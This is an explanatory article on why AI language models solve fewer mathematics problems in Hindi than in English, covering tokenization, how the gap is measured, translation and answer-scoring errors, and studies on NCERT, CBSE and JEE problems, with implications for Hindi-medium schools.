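# The gap between English and Hindi in AI mathematical reasoning, and what it means for Indian schools

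## How language models read and solve a Hindi mathematics problem

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, takes in text and produces text in reply. Many of these models have solved fewer mathematics problems in Hindi than in English, even when the problems were the same. The language gap is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points. A model that solves 90 of 100 problems in English and 80 of the same 100 in Hindi has a gap of 10 points.

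Hindi-medium pupils, who are taught in Hindi, are the most likely to run into the gap between English and Hindi. They often learn mathematics from the Hindi edition of a textbook that India's National Council of Educational Research and Training (NCERT) also publishes in English. Hindi is the language of more than 105 million Indian students, according to official 2019–20 figures cited in *Multilingual Mathematical Reasoning* (Anand, Prasad and colleagues, 2024). When an exercise proves too hard, a Hindi-medium pupil will naturally type it into a chatbot as printed or photograph the page, which requires a vision-language model, one that takes images as well as text. The chatbot may give this pupil a wrong answer where a pupil at an English-medium school, asking the same question in English, would get a right one. A wrong answer is hard to spot for a pupil who asked because they could not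 solve the exercise.

### One problem in two languages

Take a short problem of the kind found in middle-school books, invented here for illustration:

> A rectangular field is 200 metres wide. Its length is twice its width. What is the perimeter of the field?

> एक आयताकार खेत की चौड़ाई 200 मीटर है। उसकी लंबाई चौड़ाई की दोगुनी है। खेत का परिमाप कितना है?

Translated word for word, the Hindi problem reads, "One rectangular field's width 200 metres is. Its length width's double is. Field's perimeter how-much is?" The length is 400 metres, so the perimeter is 2 × (400 + 200) = 1,200 metres.

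Before the model processes either version, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, that the model reads and writes as one unit. Most current tokenizers build their vocabulary of tokens with an algorithm that starts from single bytes or characters and repeatedly joins the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large body of text, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-4 has about 100,000 tokens, and the one for GPT-4o has about 200,000. Because the text used to build the vocabulary is usually mostly English, common English words tend to stay whole, while Hindi words are more often split into several tokens.

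In Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, a consonant carries a built-in vowel, and other vowels are written as marks attached to the consonant. दोगुनी (*dogunī*, "double") has three consonants, each with a vowel sign, which a computer stores as six characters. Kapila and Bagavathy (2026) explain in *Type-Driven Tokenization for Brahmic Scripts* that a tokenizer based on frequency does not take this structure into account, so it can separate a consonant from its vowel. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) reports that the rule OpenAI's early model GPT-2 used for its first rough cut treats vowel signs as non-letters and splits words at them. That rule always separates a consonant from its vowel sign, so it breaks दोगुनी into at least six pieces, while "twice" can be a single token.

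Newer tokenizers do much better. In *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) ran 2,009 English sentences and their professional translations through nine tokenizers. GPT-4's needed 4.78 Hindi tokens for every English one, GPT-4o's needed 1.57, and a recent one from the Indian company Sarvam AI needed 1.31. Companies charge by the token, so the longer sequences also make Hindi more expensive to process. Splitting a Hindi word loses no information, because the fragments still spell it in the right order. But the model has to have learned what the sequence of fragments means, whereas an English word is often a single familiar token.

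### From tokens to an answer

The model then writes by repeating one operation, which *Geometric Realizations of Capability Spaces of Large Models and Zigzag Persistent Homology* (2026) defines as predicting the next token from the tokens so far. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of calculation. In these layers, the list for one token takes in information from the others, so the list for "double" can come to reflect which quantity is doubled. The calculation ends with a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation.

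The outcome depends on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, whose count is the usual measure of its size. *Benchmarking Hindi LLMs* (Kamath, Singla and colleagues, 2025) tests models with 2 billion to 405 billion parameters in Hindi. Developers set the parameters mainly in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, which uses a huge body of text to make the model give a higher probability to the true next token. Fine-tuning then adjusts them on a smaller set of examples, such as problems with worked solutions. Some developers add a stage of continued pre-training, which means training an existing model on more text. Anand and colleagues report that the bilingual model Hi-NOLIN was trained first on English and computer code, then on Hindi and English. An open-weight model is one whose parameters the developer publishes, so that anyone can download and run it.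 Researchers can retrain such a model and look inside it, but with a closed model they can do little more than send questions and read the replies.

In the Hindi sentence about the field's length, the words for length and width stand side by side, and की ("of") after चौड़ाई ("width") marks the width as the quantity to double. If a model attaches the doubling to the wrong noun and takes the width to be twice the length, it gets a length of 100 metres and a perimeter of 600 metres. Models misread comparisons in other languages too. *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (2026) lists misread expressions such as "double" among the errors its reviewers found.

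A model can misread a technical term just as easily. परिमाप (*parimāp*) means perimeter and क्षेत्रफल (*kṣetraphal*) means area. Both words appear in schoolbooks but rarely in everyday Hindi, so a model may have seen them far less often than their English counterparts. A model that confuses them correctly multiplies 400 by 200 but reports the area, 80,000, instead of the perimeter.

Models usually write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this can improve accuracy and indicate how a model reached its answer. One likely reason for the gain in accuracy is that the model reads its earlier steps when it predicts the next token, so once it has written "length = 400", it need not work out the length again. Mistakes also carry forward. If the model writes 400 + 200 = 700, it will probably double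 700 and answer 1,400. It may also add the length and width correctly but forget to double the sum, and answer 600.

So 600 can come from a misread sentence or a missing step, and a researcher cannot tell which from the final number alone. One remedy is to grade each stage separately. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) uses reference solutions in which every calculation is tagged, and checks whether a response contains the right starting quantities, intermediate results and final answer. In the field problem, a response that never doubles 200 shows a reading error, while one that reaches 400 and then stops at 600 has the correct length but is missing a step.

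Arithmetic slips have no obvious tie to Hindi, since 400 + 200 looks the same in both versions. They add to the language gap only if they happen more often when the question or the working is in Hindi. The reasoning language, in which the model writes its chain of thought, may well be English even when the pupil asks in Hindi. Because the two languages can differ, researchers can test reading and reasoning separately. Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025) point out in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* that steps in a foreign language are harder to check or reproduce, which is a particular problem for a pupil trying to learn the method.

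### How a right answer gets marked wrong

In a test with hundreds of problems, nobody reads every response. A short script performs answer extraction, which means finding the final answer in each response so that it can be compared with the stored one. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one such script from the data-science site Kaggle. It looks for the word "Answer" in the language of the test, deletes everything before it, removes the commas and takes the last remaining number.

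A Hindi version of that script would correctly read "उत्तर: 1,200 मीटर" ("Answer: 1,200 metres"). But Hindi also has its own digits, and a script that compares characters would not match १२०० with 1200. It would also reject 1.2 kilometres, and it would find no answer if the model left out the word उत्तर. Peter and colleagues had the same digit problem in Bengali and solved it with a table that converts each Bengali numeral. Separators can cause similar errors in other languages. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a scorer that read 114.200, the Greek way of writing 114,200, as a number just above 114.

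Opinions differ on how strictly to grade the format of an answer. Enevoldsen and colleagues ask for the final number inside a special marker and count a response as wrong if their software cannot find an answer in it, because they consider reporting the answer as asked to be part of the task. That is reasonable if another program has to use the result. But a pupil can read १२०० at a glance, so a gap made up of correct answers that the software missed is little guide to how useful the model would be for homework.

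### Three ways to state a gap

Ten points can mean very different things. Two invented models make this plain, one strong and one weak:

| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in English | 90% | 20% |
| Accuracy in Hindi | 80% | 10% |
| Language gap | 10 points | 10 points |
| Share of English accuracy kept in Hindi | 89% | 50% |
| Errors in Hindi relative to English | 2 times as many | 1.125 times as many |

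If *E* is a model's accuracy in English and *H* is its accuracy in Hindi, both in per cent, the gap is *E* − *H*, the share kept is *H* ÷ *E*, and the ratio of errors is (100 − *H*) ÷ (100 − *E*). The last two rank the models in opposite orders. The switch to Hindi is worse for the weak model when measured by the share kept, because that model gets only half as many answers right, but worse for the strong model when measured by the ratio of errors, because its wrong answers double from 10 in a hundred to 20.

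The best figure to use depends on the question. The share of English accuracy kept suits a researcher who wants to know how much of an ability carries over from one language to another. Barua and colleagues use a version of it, averaged over several languages, called "English Performance Recovered". For a school choosing a tutor, the ratio of errors is closer to what pupils would notice. It also remains informative when accuracy is high. A model that scores 99% in English and 97% in Hindi makes three times as many mistakes in Hindi, even though the gap is only 2 points and the model keeps 98% of its English accuracy.

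Each of the three measures should be reported with the English and Hindi accuracies behind it. A model that solves 5% of the problems in English cannot have a gap of more than 5 points, however bad its Hindi. *MultiLoKo* (2025), a test of local knowledge in 31 languages, also notes that weak models' scores have little room to drop. *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025) warns that relative measures can look excellent for a model that is poor in every language.

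### Why the problems must be the same

These comparisons assume that the model was given the same problems in both languages. Otherwise, the difference in scores also reflects how hard the problems are. The Hindi collection HAWP, which Anand and colleagues use, contains 2,336 word problems for grades 1 to 6, each solvable with a single operation. Problems in GSM8K, a well-known English set of grade-school word problems, take several steps. A model could easily score higher on HAWP than on GSM8K without being better at mathematics in Hindi.

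Researchers usually create Hindi test problems by translating English ones. Kamath and colleagues, at the chip maker NVIDIA, made GSM8K-Hi by machine-translating the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K and having people check each one against the English. They warn that translation can alter mathematical comparisons such as "twice that amount". Peter and colleagues examined a German translation in which an orange that cost 5 less than a watermelon had become one that cost "5 times less". A model that reads and solves such a mistranslated problem correctly is still marked wrong.

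It is also debatable what counts as "the same" problem in two languages. One problem in GSM8K-Hi is about a woman called Janet who sells her ducks' eggs at a farmers' market, and she still charges in dollars in the Hindi version. Enevoldsen and colleagues adapt currencies, units and cultural references to each language and keep only the reasoning and the operations fixed. Their approach produces problems closer to what a pupil would ask. A literal translation stays closer to the original wording, but part of any gap measured with it may come from the oddness of an American story told in Hindi.

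Unlike overall percentages, matched problems also show which problems a model solves in only one language. If a model solves 90 of 100 problems in English and 80 in Hindi, it may have solved the same 80 in both languages and another 10 only in English, or it may have solved 72 in both, 18 only in English and 8 only in Hindi. The gap is 10 points either way. In the second case, some of the differences between languages may be due to chance, because a model that picks its tokens by probability can answer the same question differently on two tries. Asking each question several times in each language can test this.

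## Tests on Indian textbook and examination problems

Indian textbooks and examination papers are useful for studying the language gap because official bodies publish many of them in both English and Hindi, so a researcher can give a model the same problem in each language without translating it. Two early studies, one by Anand and colleagues and one by Kumar and Roy (2025), in *Studying the capabilities of Large Language Models in solving Combinatorics Problems*, drew on NCERT textbooks. They tested models from 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so their scores don't show how well a chatbot would serve a pupil today. The studies are still worth examining closely because people have drawn practical conclusions from them.

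### Textbook problems in a machine translation

Anand and colleagues built the IndiMathQA dataset, starting with 598 problems from NCERT textbooks for grades 10 to 12, on topics such as sets, trigonometry and the binomial theorem. Five experts sorted these into 136 easy, 218 medium and 244 hard problems. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. GPT-4 then wrote variations on the problems, which the experts corrected, and the set grew to 7,823 problems.

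The team translated everything into Hindi with the largest version of Meta's Llama 3 instead of using NCERT's own Hindi edition. The paper says that experts reviewed all the data, but gives no error rate for the translation.

The main purpose of the study was to improve small models by fine-tuning. The scores below are its "base" scores, from before that training. The number at the end of a model's name is its parameter count in billions, and a minus sign means the model did better in Hindi.

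| Model | English, % (easy / medium / hard) | Hindi, % (easy / medium / hard) | Language gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92 / 90 / 81 | 91 / 83 / 70 | 1 / 7 / 11 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 68 / 60 / 43 | 72 / 60 / 48 | −4 / 0 / −5 |
| WizardMath-7B | 64 / 48 / 44 | 61 / 46 / 36 | 3 / 2 / 8 |
| Mistral-7B | 39 / 30 / 24 | 22 / 14 / 10 | 17 / 16 / 14 |
| LLaMA-7B | 36 / 28 / 21 | 17 / 11 / 8 | 19 / 17 / 13 |
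| OpenHathi-7B | 36 / 26 / 20 | 32 / 28 / 24 | 4 / −2 / −4 |
| Hi-NOLIN-9B | 30 / 21 / 16 | 30 / 26 / 24 | 0 / −5 / −8 |
| MAmmoTH-7B | 27 / 13 / 11 | 27 / 22 / 18 | 0 / −9 / −7 |
| Airavata-7B | 21 / 12 / 9 | 14 / 10 / 6 | 7 / 2 / 3 |
| LLeMMA-7B | 14 / 12 / 9 | 11 / 8 / 5 | 3 / 4 / 4 |

GPT-4 was almost level on easy problems but lost 11 points on hard ones, where its errors rose from 19 in a hundred to 30. LLaMA-7B seems to follow the opposite pattern, with a gap that narrows from 19 points to 13. That is only because its English score left less and less room to fall. It kept 47% of its English accuracy on easy problems and 38% on hard ones. Measured that way, Hindi cost both models more as the mathematics got harder. (Anand and colleagues put the closed models' overall lead down to their far larger parameter counts.)

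Four of the ten models did better in Hindi than in English on at least some difficulty levels. This is not very surprising for OpenHathi and Hi-NOLIN, since their developers had trained them on Hindi text. Gemini 1.0 Pro's result is harder to explain, and MAmmoTH's is harder still. MAmmoTH is an English model fine-tuned on 13 mathematical datasets, yet it solved 22% of the medium problems in Hindi and 13% of the same problems in English. The paper does not explain why.

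The translation may have made some problems easier. Khattar, Chhabra and colleagues, in *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), found that a capable model sometimes corrects a faulty English problem while translating it. But they saw this in programming exercises, and occasional corrections could hardly explain a score that rises by two thirds. A fault in the marking seems at least as likely.

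The base scores may not come from untrained models, because according to one passage of the paper, the "base" models had already been fine-tuned on the whole English dataset. If so, the small open models' English scores are too high for a fair comparison, and the gaps between their English and Hindi scores are too wide. This doubt doesn't apply to GPT-4 and Gemini, which the team did not fine-tune.

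The team set aside 30% of each level for testing, which would be about 246 easy problems and 1,360 hard ones. On that basis, GPT-4's one-point gap on easy problems amounts to two or three problems, and its 11-point gap on hard ones to about 150. The larger gap is weaker evidence of a real difference than 150 problems would suggest, because the 4,533 hard problems were all derived from 244 originals, about 19 from each. A model that misunderstands one Hindi term may therefore get a whole group of near-copies wrong.

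### Arithmetic written in Hindi

Anand and colleagues also used HAWP, the collection of one-step Hindi word problems. Sharma, Mishra and Sharma had published it in 2022 without worked solutions, so GPT-4 wrote some and the five experts corrected them. Without an English version to compare, HAWP cannot measure a language gap, but it does give an idea of how well the models of the time coped with simple Hindi. These are the shares of problems solved when the prompt contained no worked examples:

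| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| WizardMath-7B | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| LLeMMA-7B | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| OpenHathi-7B | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

Three models share a multiplication score of 0.22, which suggests that the test had few multiplication problems, perhaps nine. Scores on nine problems can only be multiples of one ninth (0.11, 0.22, 0.33 and so on). The paper reports 20 multiplication scores across all its experiments, and 19 of them fit this pattern, allowing for some rounding down. The exception, 0.34, is off by 0.01. All 20 division scores fit multiples of one twelfth, and all 20 subtraction scores fit multiples of one fortieth.

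So the models were probably tested on about nine multiplication problems, twelve division problems and forty subtraction problems. The addition scores suggest roughly fifty addition problems. The total is a little over a hundred, whereas 30% of HAWP's 2,336 problems would be about 700.

Gemini's perfect score in multiplication therefore beats GPT-4's 0.88 by one problem. With eight right out of nine, a model's true accuracy could plausibly be anything from about 52% to more than 99%. The multiplication and division columns are based on too few problems to rank the models.

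The paper also gives each model an overall HAWP score, but some of these cannot be averages of the numbers above. LLeMMA-7B's overall score is 12%, lower than its score on any single operation. The overall scores must come from different problems or a different set-up.

The addition and subtraction scores are based on more problems. When the prompt included a few solved examples, LLeMMA-7B's score rose from 0.49 to 0.82 in addition and from 0.63 to 0.90 in subtraction. The examples probably clarified what kind of response the question called for, since a few examples can hardly teach a model Hindi or arithmetic. Some of the low Hindi scores of small models in this period probably reflect similar confusion about the expected response.

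### Counting problems from both editions of the textbook

Kumar and Roy, at the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur, avoided translation by taking about 100 problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting arrangements and selections, from NCERT's English textbook and finding the same problems in the Hindi edition. (They give the total as 100 in the text, but the five categories in their table add up to 99.) They tested LLaMA3-8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, changing only the language of the problem and keeping the instructions around it the same.

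All three models did worse in Hindi. The gap ranged from 8 points for GPT-4 to 14 for GPT-3.5. Kumar and Roy concluded that large models like GPT-4 could be "readily deployed" in Hindi-medium schools, especially in rural India.

Their scoring rule makes that conclusion look better supported than it is. They ran every prompt three times and counted a problem as solved if any of the three answers was right. Suppose a strong model has an 80% chance of solving each problem in English on one try and a 60% chance in Hindi. Over three independent tries, its chance of at least one right answer is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, in English and 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%, in Hindi, so the 20-point gap shrinks to less than 6 points. For a weak model with chances of 20% and 10%, the same rule gives 48.8% and 27.1%, so a 10-point gap grows to nearly 22. The rule can therefore make a strong model's language gap look smaller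 relative to those of weaker models, both by narrowing its own gap and by widening theirs.

It also poorly reflects use at home, where a pupil usually reads one response and could not pick the right one out of three.

Kumar and Roy separately checked how well the models understood Hindi, using ten Hindi passages from NCERT books with five questions each. LLaMA3-8B answered 50% correctly, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both scored 76%. There was no English version for comparison, and with only 50 questions, a score of 76% could reflect a true level anywhere from the low 60s to the high 80s. GPT-4 got 12 of the 50 questions wrong, which, taken at face value, is a weak case for using it in a Hindi-medium classroom. Its tie with GPT-3.5 is odd, since the two models had the smallest and the largest gaps in mathematics.

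A better clue to the difference between them is how often they identified the type of problem correctly. Kumar and Roy asked each model to classify each problem as one of five types, such as a permutation with restrictions, before solving it. GPT-4 named the right type for 63% of the problems in both languages. GPT-3.5 fell from 46% in English to 17% in Hindi, and LLaMA3-8B from 24% to 15%.

Having the models name the problem type first raised overall accuracy by 1 to 5 points. LLaMA3-8B gained the most, even though it usually named the wrong type, and its English accuracy dropped when the researchers supplied the correct one. They could not explain this. With about 100 problems, a 5-point gain is only about five problems and may be due to chance alone.

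The case for using GPT-4 in schools rested on whether it gave correct answers on one topic in one textbook. Kumar and Roy did not assess whether the explanations were clear or correct, and no pupils took part. The monthly fee for GPT-4 at the time was another obstacle. The free chatbot, which the researchers considered the most accessible to students, ran on GPT-3.5, the model with the widest gap.

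### When an 8-point gap could be luck

GPT-4's gap may have been due to chance. Kumar and Roy report an overall score for each language but not how many problems a model solved in only one of them, which is needed to judge whether a gap is larger than chance would produce.

If a model solves 14 of 100 problems only in English and 6 only in Hindi, the gap is 14 − 6 = 8 points. The other 80 problems, which it gets either right in both languages or wrong in both, don't show which language is easier for it. If language made no difference, each of the 20 problems solved in only one language would be like a coin toss, equally likely to be solved in English or Hindi. The chance that 20 tosses split 14 to 6 or more unevenly, in either direction, is about 0.12. Researchers call this chance the *p*-value, and by convention they want it below 0.05 before they rule out luck.

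If the model instead solves 8 problems only in English and none only in Hindi, the gap is again 8 points, but the chance of eight tosses all landing the same way is 0.008. A larger test also makes luck a less likely explanation. A split of 28 to 12 among 200 problems gives the same 8-point gap as 14 to 6 among 100, in the same proportions, but its *p*-value is about 0.02.

This calculation takes little effort. It is a form of McNemar's test, which Swastik R (2026) used in *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* to compare English with six Indian languages.

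In the example with the 14-to-6 split, the data would fit a true gap of anything from roughly zero to 17 points, so a *p*-value of 0.12 would not have shown that GPT-4 was equally good in both languages, either. A school would want to know whether the gap was closer to zero or to 17 points.

### Examination papers as images

The clearest paired result comes from *GanitBench* (Bandooni and Subburaj, 2025), which uses official examination papers in both English and Hindi. Some are from the Central Board of Secondary Education (CBSE), a national school board that sets examinations at the end of classes 10 and 12. The others are from JEE Advanced, the harder form of the Joint Entrance Examination, which selects students for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The researchers cut each question out of the paper as an image, so a model had to read the print and any diagram as well as do the mathematics.

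The paper gives the size of the set as 1,527 in some places and 1,531 in another. The correct figure is 1,527. The other comes from a table that overstates the English and Hindi counts by two each. Both figures count images, so a question that appears in two languages counts twice.

Bandooni and Subburaj tested two inexpensive models of 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. They also applied a rule they call "Double Lock", which counts a question as solved only if the model gets both the English and the Hindi version right. These are the results without worked examples in the prompt:

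| Examination and model | English | Hindi | Double Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBSE, GPT-4o mini | 72.8% | 48.6% | 44.2% |
| CBSE, Claude 3 Haiku | 35.7% | 15.6% | 8.5% |
| JEE Advanced, GPT-4o mini | 21.1% | 10.1% | 0.0% |
| JEE Advanced, Claude 3 Haiku | 12.6% | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The CBSE part consists of 518 true pairs. The three percentages imply that GPT-4o mini solved 229 questions in both languages, 148 only in English, 23 only in Hindi and 118 in neither. A split of 148 to 23 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between English and Hindi is 24 percentage points, three times the gap that Kumar and Roy found for GPT-4. When GPT-4o mini solved a question in Hindi, it also solved the English version about nine times in ten.

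Claude 3 Haiku was much less consistent across the two languages. It solved 81 questions in Hindi but only 44 of those in English, and it solved another 141 only in English.

The low Double Lock scores are weaker evidence that models struggle outside English than Bandooni and Subburaj suggest. A Double Lock score can never be higher than the lower of the two ordinary scores, and a model whose answers vary from one try to the next would lose marks even if it were given the same English question twice. The imbalance between 148 and 23 is better evidence of a language effect.

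Double Lock does, however, give a good indication of how often a bilingual class could rely on the model whichever language a pupil used. For GPT-4o mini on CBSE questions, that was less than half the time.

The JEE results are much weaker evidence. The English set has 293 questions from 2016 to 2024 and the Hindi set has 198 from 2019 to 2024, so the two scores do not come from the same questions. The scores are also so low that guessing matters. Picking options at random would get about 7% of the Hindi questions right, and Haiku's apparent advantage in Hindi comes from only a few questions.

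The Double Lock score of zero is probably a mistake. GPT-4o mini solved 20 JEE questions in Hindi and about a fifth of the English versions. Even if its successes in the two languages were unrelated, the chance that it solved no question in both would be around 1%. It scored 5.6% when the prompt included two worked examples.

Hindi examination papers often print the English term in brackets after a technical word, to help pupils who know the concept by its English name. A question about घनमूल, for instance, adds "a cube root of unity". The researchers painted over these glosses so that the models would see almost nothing but Hindi, which made the questions harder than the originals. That makes sense as a test of Hindi, but a pupil who photographs the page would send the English terms too, so the gap in actual use may have been smaller than 24 points.

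The marking could have widened or narrowed the gap. The researchers read every response themselves, which avoids the errors of automatic answer extraction. But they rejected answers in the wrong format, and they do not say how often this happened in each language.

### Newer models on the entrance examination

By 2025 the strongest models had largely closed the gap between Hindi and English on JEE Advanced. In *mmJEE-Eval*, Mukherjee and Ghosh (2025) tested 17 models on images of 1,460 questions from the official English and Hindi papers of 2019 to 2025. Their examples show that they left the English glosses in the Hindi questions. A third of the questions are mathematics and the rest are physics and chemistry, and the comparison of languages combines all three subjects.

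GPT-5 scored 86.9% in English and 83.3% in Hindi. It answered 7.3% of the question pairs correctly only in English and 3.7% only in Hindi. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better in Hindi, with 83.3% compared with 79.4% in English. The gap was wider among open-weight models. Llama 4 Maverick scored 55.7% in English and 46.3% in Hindi, and the smaller InternVL 3.5 30B scored 27.2% in English and 10.4% in Hindi, where it did barely better than guessing.

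The table behind these figures probably covers all seven years of the examination, although its caption says it covers only 2025. Maverick's two scores average 51.0%, close to its 50.9% on all seven years but well above its 43.8% on the 2025 papers, and other models show the same pattern. This matters because the older papers may have been in the models' training data. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored 4 to 5 points lower on the 2025 questions than on earlier ones.

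Accuracy scores don't capture some failures that a pupil would notice at once. Given a Hindi physics question with English instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its whole solution in German. It lost the mark for rounding, because its answer was 0.162 and the examiners' was 0.16, but the German would have been a bigger problem for a Hindi-medium pupil.

The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. *IndicEval* (Bharti, Azad and colleagues, 2026) collected real examination questions in both languages, including 85 JEE mathematics questions in English and 80 in Hindi, but it reports no results for mathematics. In JEE physics, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 67.6% in English and 52.3% in Hindi when given only the question. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, it scored 75.9% and 77.1%. The two sets of questions are not exact pairs, and the percentages fit 108 English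 and 109 Hindi questions instead of the 95 and 90 that the paper lists. Still, because the 15-point gap disappeared when the instructions changed, it cannot have come purely from a failure to read Hindi.

*Aryabhata 2* (2026) reports scores of 100% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 99.1% for GPT-5 Mini on the mathematics questions of JEE Advanced 2025. The percentages are consistent with 29 questions, each answered four times. The figures are not split by language, but a model that makes almost no mistakes in English can have a noticeable gap only if it does much worse in Hindi.

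The most recent results, from October 2026, suggest that good open-weight models have also become strong in Indian languages. In *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs*, Khattar and colleagues used models to translate a set of English JEE questions into several Indian languages, and people checked some of the translations. On the mathematics questions, Google's Gemma-4-31B averaged 95.9% across the languages, and Sarvam AI's largest model averaged 74.0%. The paper reports no separate score for Hindi or for English, so the gap between the two on these questions remains unknown.

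The model Muse-Glimmer-30B scored 31% on the JEE mathematics questions but 95% on a translated set of competition problems. It most likely gave its JEE answers in a form that the scoring software did not accept, which is a reason to check any low score.

The only direct comparison with English in that study uses MILU, a large collection of questions from Indian examinations in many subjects. All ten models with complete results scored higher in English than their average across the Indian languages, though the gap was much smaller for the strongest. Before running the test, the team removed more than 3,000 faulty entries, including over 2,200 incomplete questions and 480 that referred to a missing figure or passage.

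## Tests on translated problems, and errors made by translation and scoring

Researchers can translate a well-known set of English problems into Hindi and compare many models on the same problems. But a translation error or a fault in the scoring software often lowers the score in only one language. If that language is Hindi, the results look the same as if the model were bad at Hindi.

### What the checkers changed in GSM8K-Hi

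Google Cloud's translation service produced the first Hindi version of GSM8K-Hi, and Kamath and colleagues had five NVIDIA employees proficient in Hindi check it. The checkers flagged about 10% of the problems, or roughly 130, and worked with the developers to correct the wording.

One correction was to the problem in which Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest for 2 dollars each. The machine translated "with four" as चार से (*chār se*), and a checker changed this to चार अंडों से (*chār aṇḍõ se*), "with four eggs". The word से also means "from", so a reader could take the first version to mean that Janet starts baking at four o'clock. That reader would count 13 eggs to sell instead of 9 and answer 26 dollars instead of 18.

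Most people would probably have understood the first version. The 10% therefore includes some wording that was merely unclear, so it does not measure how many machine-translated problems were impossible to solve.

The Hindi scores range from 27.0% for Google's small Gemma-2-2b to 96.3% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B at its highest reasoning setting. Llama-3.1-8B scored 61.3% and Llama-3.1-405B scored 86.3%. Kamath and colleagues give no English scores, so their results cannot show a language gap on their own. Gemma-2-2b's low score, for example, may be due to weak Hindi or weak mathematics.

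### English scores for three of the models

*MGSM-Pro* (2026) gives English scores for three of these models on MGSM, a set of 250 GSM8K problems in English and ten other languages. Peter and colleagues give somewhat higher English scores for two of the three. The ranges in the English column below reflect these two sources. The ranges in the Hindi column run from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting.

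| Model | English, 250 problems | Hindi, 1,319 problems | Approximate gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.4% | 93.4–96.3% | 0–3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95.6–97.6% | 80.6–83.4% | 12–17 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 95.6–98.4% | 78.1% | 17–20 |

These comparisons are rough because different teams ran the English and Hindi tests with different instructions and scoring software. With only 250 English problems, chance could also move a score by two or three points.

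Still, a gap of 17 points or more for Gemma needs an explanation, and faulty Hindi problems can account for little of it. Gemma got about 289 of the 1,319 problems wrong, while GPT-OSS-120B got only about 49 wrong at its best setting. At least 240 of Gemma's errors were therefore on problems that GPT-OSS-120B solved in the same Hindi wording. (A strong model can sometimes see past a clumsy translation that misleads a weaker one, but hardly 240 times in a set that people have checked.)

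Answer extraction is a more plausible cause, because it can fail for one model and work for another. GSM8K's reference solutions end with four hash marks and the final number. A scorer that required this ending would reject a correct answer in an ordinary Hindi sentence. Kamath and colleagues used LM-Eval-Harness, a widely used testing program also used for the English set, but they do not report how often it failed to find an answer. GPT-OSS-20B's score barely changed between the medium and high reasoning settings, from 83.41% to 83.44%. This would make sense if many of its remaining errors had little to do with reasoning.

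### Why French looked harder than Swahili

Peter and colleagues at Google showed how large translation and scoring errors can be. They first compared eleven models on MGSM, which has no Hindi version but includes two other Indian languages, Bengali and Telugu. Every model did worse in every other language than in English.

The French scores made the team suspicious. GPT-5 solved 97.6% of the problems in English and 95.2% in Swahili, but only 80.0% in French, even though models have far more French text than Swahili text to learn from. Other models also did unusually badly in French. The team therefore looked at the problems that models solved in one language and missed in another.

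Some of the professional translations were wrong. In one English problem, a glass costs 5 dollars "but every second glass costs only 60% of the price". In the German version, every glass after the first gets the discount, so ten glasses cost 32 dollars instead of 40. Another translation dropped "not" from a question about how many girls were not in the girl scouts.

An error in the English original can affect every language. In one problem, Adrien earns 40,000 dollars, which is 30% more than Lylah, and both salaries then rise by 40%. They now earn about 99,077 dollars in total, but the stored answer is 95,200. The problem's writer evidently meant that Lylah earned 30% less than Adrien. Other problems were ambiguous, including one that asks how many fish two people caught, where the answer includes starfish.

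The Kaggle scoring script caused further errors, both with Bengali digits and with other ways of writing numbers. It read "2.000", a way of writing two thousand in French, as 2. It also deleted commas, which would turn a price of 12,50 into 1250.

### How the team repaired the test

The team used the models to find translations that might be wrong, because having people check all 2,500 translated problems would have been slow and expensive. When most of the strong models failed a translated problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro translated it again, and the team used Gemini to check that the new version kept all the relevant facts. The team then tested the models on the new version. If they still failed, the team repeated the process or reworded the English original to remove an ambiguity.

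The researchers replaced the scoring script with one that takes the last number anywhere in the response, drops two zeros after a comma or full stop, and converts Bengali digits. They warn that this simple rule may not suit other tests.

The models themselves stayed the same. These are some of the scores before and after each repair, in per cent:

| Model and language | Original test | New scoring only | New problems only | Both repairs | English, both repairs |
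|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, French | 80.0 | 90.0 | 88.0 | 98.4 | 99.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Bengali | 90.4 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 98.8 | 99.6 |
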